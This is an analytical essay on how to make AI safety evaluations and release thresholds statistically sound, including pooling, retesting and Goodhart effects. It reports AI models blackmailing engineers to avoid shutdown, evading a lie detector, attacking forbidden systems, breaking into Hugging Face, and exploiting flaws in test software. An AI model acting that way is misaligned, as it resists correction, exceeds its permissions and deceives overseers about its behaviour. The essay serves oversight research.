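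estimate = μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (Z − μ)

Here Z is the property's observed failure rate and σ is its standard error. μ is the average rate across properties, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates around μ.

Suppose a model's failure rates on its well-tested properties average 4%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. On a new property, it fails 6 of 50 cases, or 12%. The standard error is 4.6 points, so the new result gets a weight of 0.16. The pooled estimate is 5.3%, with an upper limit of about 8.9%. The model would pass a rule that requires the upper limit to be below 10%. The same 50 cases analysed alone give an upper limit of 24%.

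The pooled figure is better if the new property resembles the others, because the six failures were then probably bad luck. If those failures have a separate cause, pooling hides a real warning. The data on refusals and truthfulness suggest that a developer should pool different topics of harmful request before pooling refusals with honesty.

The UK AI Security Institute has built partial pooling into its software for analysing evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends it particularly for tests with fewer than 20 results, which are common because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. The software reports a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions right. Averaging all the answers would give about 78%, because most questions tested reasoning.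 The pooled model instead put overall performance midway between the coding and reasoning scores.

The method also needs a prior. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a stated prior can at least be criticized, and they recommend checking what it implies before running the analysis. In their own example, the prior puts the spread between kinds of task at around 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale, but coding and reasoning differed by about 1.8. The data largely override the prior when there are thousands of answers, but with 20 answers and a spread fixed at 0.1, the estimate for a new kind of task would keep only about 5% of its measured difference from the average.

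Pooling can even produce a prediction for a property with no data, but the prediction depends heavily on how many other properties the developer has measured. Suppose the average is again 4%, the observed standard deviation is two points, and the properties are a random sample from a bell curve. The upper end of the 95% range for the next property is then about 8% after 20 measured properties and 10% after five, but 35% after two, because two properties are too few to show how much properties vary.

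Partial pooling has worked with far more groups than most AI developers have. *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for Tailoring Metric Thresholds* (2018) used it to adapt thresholds for a measure of software quality to 115 projects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had only five laboratory tasks and analysed them both separately and with pooling. A release rule could require both analyses and count a property as passed only if it passes in each. This gives up some of the benefit of pooling but prevents good results on other properties from excusing a bad one.

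### Testing more properties and finding new ones

A developer with a fixed number of prompts can test more properties by using fewer prompts for each. With 5,000 prompts, it could test five properties with 1,000 prompts each. If there were no failures, the upper limit on each failure rate would be 0.3%, but up to 45% of the untested properties could still fail, even if the five were chosen at random. If the developer instead tested 50 properties with 100 prompts each and again found no failures, the limit on each rate would rise to 3%, but the share of untested properties that could fail would drop to about 6%. Testing more properties is better for finding a neglected problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy, while using more prompts per property is better for harms where even a 1% failure rate would be unacceptable.

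Better-chosen prompts can make the wide test cheaper. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten prompts, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, could closely reproduce its score on several full benchmarks at 1% to 3% of the cost. The savings could fund tests of new properties. But this short test estimates a model's overall score, and ten prompts are too few to rule out a failure that happens once in a hundred.

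Both approaches require someone to have thought of the property. To find the others, reviewers or an automated search can look through the model's outputs for anything objectionable and sort what they find into types. A formula by Alan Turing and I. J. Good then estimates how much they are still missing:

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all failures found

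If reviewers find 200 failures and 12 types appear only once, about 6% of further failures will be of a type they haven't seen. This estimate measures how complete the search is without a list of every property. It weights failures by frequency, not harm, so the unseen types could include the most harmful ones. It also assumes that reviewers recognise a failure when they see it, which is hard for subtle deception.

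### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, the developer gives the model to a small group, watches for problems and expands access only if the results meet conditions it set beforehand. xAI's 2026 framework allows it to limit some functions to trusted partners, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI planned an optional "alpha" phase. Real use can reveal failures that no one thought to test for, and a staged release limits how many people encounter them at first.

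Even a small stage of a popular product's release reaches many people. One per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 was five million people. If each had one conversation, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would happen about five times. Most tests before release could not find a failure nearly that rare, but these five failures would affect real people. Volunteers may also use the model differently from everyone else, so finding few problems in the first stage doesn't guarantee that the second will go well.

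The developer also has to watch for the right things. OpenAI had already tried the sycophantic GPT-4o on a small number of users, and it took their ratings as a reason to go ahead. It noticed the problem only after the full release, and the rollback then took about 24 hours. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't roll the release back, so it has to stage the release while it still controls access.

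## Keeping the test informative once release depends on it

A test can lose its value once developers need their models to pass it. They train on similar tasks, retest after a failure and keep whichever version scores best. The score can then improve while the models' robustness stays the same. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

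Anthropic saw this in its own training. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in them. This cut its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to the examples cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples cut it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misalignment in held-out automated audits, so it made the problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it.

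The researchers got the same improvement by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. This training set was much less like the test and 1/28 the size of the larger set, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. The clearest sign that a test is no longer informative is therefore that its scores improve while scores on fresh tests of the same property stay the same.

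### Selecting models with a test or training them on it

Suppose 20% of a developer's candidate models are bad, and 95% of good models and 30% of bad ones pass its test. Out of 100 candidates, 76 good models and 6 bad ones pass, so a passing model is bad about 7% of the time. Now suppose the developer trains the candidates against the test, and this makes the bad ones pass as often as the good ones without making them any better. Then 19 bad models pass, and a passing model is bad 20% of the time, the same as a model chosen at random without the test.

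Some AI safety researchers conclude that developers should use a test for misalignment only to accept or reject finished models. Training against the test changes a model in small steps that raise its score. If a small change can turn a bad model that fails into a bad model that passes, training will probably find that change before it makes the model good. Discarding a failed model and training a new one by another method doesn't train any model to pass the test. If each new candidate has the same independent 20% chance of being bad, the 7% figure holds no matter how many candidates the developer rejects.

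One objection is that most candidates may be bad. If 80% of them were, 56% of the models that passed would be bad, even if none had been trained on the test.

Candidates from the same developer may also share flaws. Suppose there is an 80% chance that all of the developer's methods work and a 20% chance that none do. A developer that keeps testing candidates until one passes will then release a bad model 20% of the time. Even one failure is a serious warning, because if the first candidate fails and the second passes, the second is bad about 53% of the time. Anyone judging a pass therefore needs to know how many earlier candidates failed.

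Selection can distort the score too. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true failure rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on 200 prompts. The best version will typically show about five failures, or 2.5%, by luck. The developer can correct this by retesting the chosen version on new prompts. More subtly, developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so repeated selection gradually fits the model to the test, as training on it would.

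The strongest reply to the argument is that training on a test may also make some bad models good. In the example, training would have to cut the share of bad models from 20% to below 7% to make up for the test no longer distinguishing good models from bad ones. A developer can do better by training on one test and holding another back. If training halves the share of bad models to 10%, and the held-out test still passes only 30% of them, about 3% of passing models are bad.

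*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested what happens when a lie detector influences training. The detector read a model's internal activity and helped label the training examples. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth earned 1 and a detected lie lost 1, so the best strategy was still to lie without getting caught.

How often the models lied depended on the training method. When models wrote their own answers during training and could discover what worked, some learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector was more accurate or the penalty for moving away from the original model was stronger. Models that learned only from fixed pairs of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

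Training against a detector is therefore risky but does not always fail, at least for small models that had already learned to be honest. Cundy and Gleave could tell honesty from evasion because they checked the answers against known facts; with the detector alone, both would have looked like success.

### Testing the same model again

Retesting a failed model is different from replacing it. A bad model with a 5% chance of passing will pass at least once in ten independent tries 40% of the time. With the weaker test from the example, which passes 30% of bad models, the effect is much faster:

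| Tries allowed | Bad models that pass at least once | Share of passing models that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% |
| 3 | 66% | 14% |
| 10 | 97% | 20% |

After ten tries, the test provides almost no information. These figures assume that the results are independent, as when the developer draws new prompts every time. If a bad model fails for the same reason every time, retesting does less harm. But a developer that makes a small change to a failed model and calls it a new candidate is nearly retesting the old one, and should count the attempt against the error allowance for the whole series.

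### What OpenAI kept out of Astra's training

OpenAI used several held-out tests for GPT-6 Astra. In its test of fixed jailbreak prompts, half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts and between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts in four categories of biology and violence. GPT-5.6 Sol refused between 5.8% and 59%, but the comparison is unfair to Sol because the attackers designed the prompts to beat earlier models.

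These percentages combine the held-out attacker with the familiar one. If all of Astra's cybersecurity failures came from the held-out half, it failed on 17% of those prompts. Separate figures would show how well its resistance carries over to new attackers. The tests with longer conversations are better evidence of this, because all the attackers were held out and quite different from those in training. Astra still did better than earlier models on those tests.

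An outside company, Gray Swan, tested Astra with 1,810 prompt injections. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for Sol. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted similar attacks on 99.79% of queries. The two figures measure different things, but the outside test shows there was still plenty of room for improvement.

OpenAI also built some tests after Astra's training had ended, including the barrier test and the one in which a second model rejects Astra's action. Astra can't have trained on these tests, but it may have trained on similar tasks, and the blackmail experiment shows why this matters. Outsiders would need to see the training tasks to judge how new the tests were.

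After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a *honeypot*, a trap that offers a model a chance to misbehave. It gave models extremely hard hacking problems and hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the models had no permission to attack. Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says it didn't design any training tasks to target this test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

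On 9 September, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added an account of how the tests related to training and more detail on the tests' limits. The card now warns that a test without failures doesn't show that Astra will behave reliably elsewhere, and that readers should also consider Astra's remaining failures, its evaluation awareness and the weaknesses of monitoring. It describes the honeypot as limited evidence because the test covers only two planted services. OpenAI also explained more clearly that it can count Astra's reasoning about graders only when Astra writes it down. These limits are important and would have been more useful to readers at launch.

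### Did Astra improve, or only its scores?

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, finds the sudden drops to about zero discouraging. As quoted by Transformer, he thinks they suggest "papering over specific problems" without fixing the model's underlying drives. The results do vary a lot between tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
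| Follows improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Tries to get past a barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in a realistic workplace | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Draws a serious flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first two tests show the largest improvements and most closely resemble the Hugging Face incident, in which agents used a message board to coordinate. This fits Greenblatt's explanation, but it also fits a more innocent one, since attacking a forbidden system is a clear violation, while much of the misbehaviour in ordinary work involves judgement about what the user would want. OpenAI also repeatedly revised the message-board test to bring out bad behaviour. If it did this while observing Sol's behaviour, the revisions partly account for Sol's 52%.

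At worst, a zero by itself is no evidence either way about whether a model is misaligned. Some critics treat zeros as a sign of misalignment because a model that misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it would avoid an obvious trap, but an aligned model would avoid the trap too.

More worryingly, Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges. The system card gives no figure for Sol on this test, so it doesn't show whether Astra had improved. But the 12% figure does show that the zero result on the honeypot doesn't extend to every similar situation. Running Sol on the same challenges would test OpenAI's claim of progress much better than another honeypot would.

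### When a test wears out

A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, points out that this isn't always bad, because models may really have solved the task. A saturated safety test can still catch a new model that does worse, but it shouldn't count as evidence that one passing model is safer than another.

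OpenAI retired several saturated tests of hacking and prompt injection before Astra's release. It kept ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, and Astra scored 100%. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different past flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's best success rate on the new version was 31.5%, and GPT-6 Sol, which had scored 81.7% on the original, scored 5.5%. The new version separates the two models far better. It also uses stricter scoring, so memory may explain only part of the drop.

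A test can also be faulty from the start. In one biology test, models had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many do. Some earlier versions of Astra worked out that only one did, from a setting in the test software with "single_true" in its name. OpenAI retired this test. It also retired one that scored DNA designs with a prediction program, because a model could do well by copying the program's mistakes. It reported Astra's results on both tests one last time, which lets readers check that the change of tests didn't hide a bad result.

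The three new biology tests have provisional thresholds, based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored on the safe side of all three. OpenAI had begun work on replacing the old tests before it tested Astra, but it doesn't say in the card whether it set the new thresholds before seeing Astra's scores.

Even a small update to a test can change what a threshold means. On 22 September, OpenAI published results from slightly revised alignment tests. The rate at which Sol, the older model included only for comparison, tried to get around a rejected action rose from 5% to 7.3%. Sol would have passed a 6% cap on the first version and failed it on the second. OpenAI ran Astra and Sol on both versions, so readers can still compare the two models.

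The software around the model can affect its score even more. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 62.7% on an ARC Prize benchmark with ARC Prize's own software and 99.9% with OpenAI's.

Corrections also need a public record. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of false statements, went from 4.2% to 2% within hours, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4%. Astra's rate had been 66% lower than Sol's, and after the change it was 79% lower. OpenAI later restored the original figures. The change may have been an honest mistake, but readers of the announcement had to rely on an internet archive to notice it. The system card is much better in this respect because it has a dated change log.

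### How to change a measure

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for retiring or repairing tests. The steps are to assess the test, publish a report with the reasons and a timetable, and notify the test's users. The paper recommends an independent review board and a way to appeal. It would also let governments and other outsiders retire a test, because AI companies have little incentive to give up one that makes their models look good.

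They don't say how bad a test must get before it has to go, and their proposal covers benchmarks in general. A release rule also needs protection against changes that help one particular model. It could work like this:

1. **Set the conditions for review in advance.** When the developer adopts a test, it names a review date and the findings that would trigger an earlier review. These could include near-perfect scores for two models in a row, test questions in the training data, or a gap of a stated size between the old questions and fresh ones.
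2. **Check the test between releases.** Staff who don't train the model run an unchanged older model on the test, try new questions and compare a sample of the grader's verdicts with human labels. They check tests that models passed as carefully as those that models failed, because a developer has more reason to look for faults after a failure.
3. **Choose the smallest change that fixes the problem.** Leaked or wrongly labelled questions can be replaced. If the grader or software has changed, the threshold needs recalibrating. If the test no longer measures the property, the developer retires it.
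4. **Run the old and new versions side by side.** At least two earlier models should take both, including one close to the threshold. The new threshold should then reflect the same level of harm as the old one, even if the number is different.
5. **Keep the old verdict until there is a new one.** If a model fails a test that the developer then retires, it remains blocked until it passes the replacement. Otherwise a developer could remove an obstacle by declaring it out of date.
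6. **Separate the people who propose a change from those who approve it.** The team that wants to release the model can propose a new threshold, but an independent board or outside evaluator has to approve it.
7. **Loosen a threshold only for future candidates.** The board must approve a looser threshold before anyone sees the results of the first model it will apply to. It can tighten one at any time, including after a model has passed. An exception for one model leaves the threshold as it was.
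8. **Publish every change.** A dated log gives the old and new values, the reason, the person who approved the change and whether earlier scores are still comparable. If the developer drops a numerical limit without replacing it, as xAI did, the log should say so.
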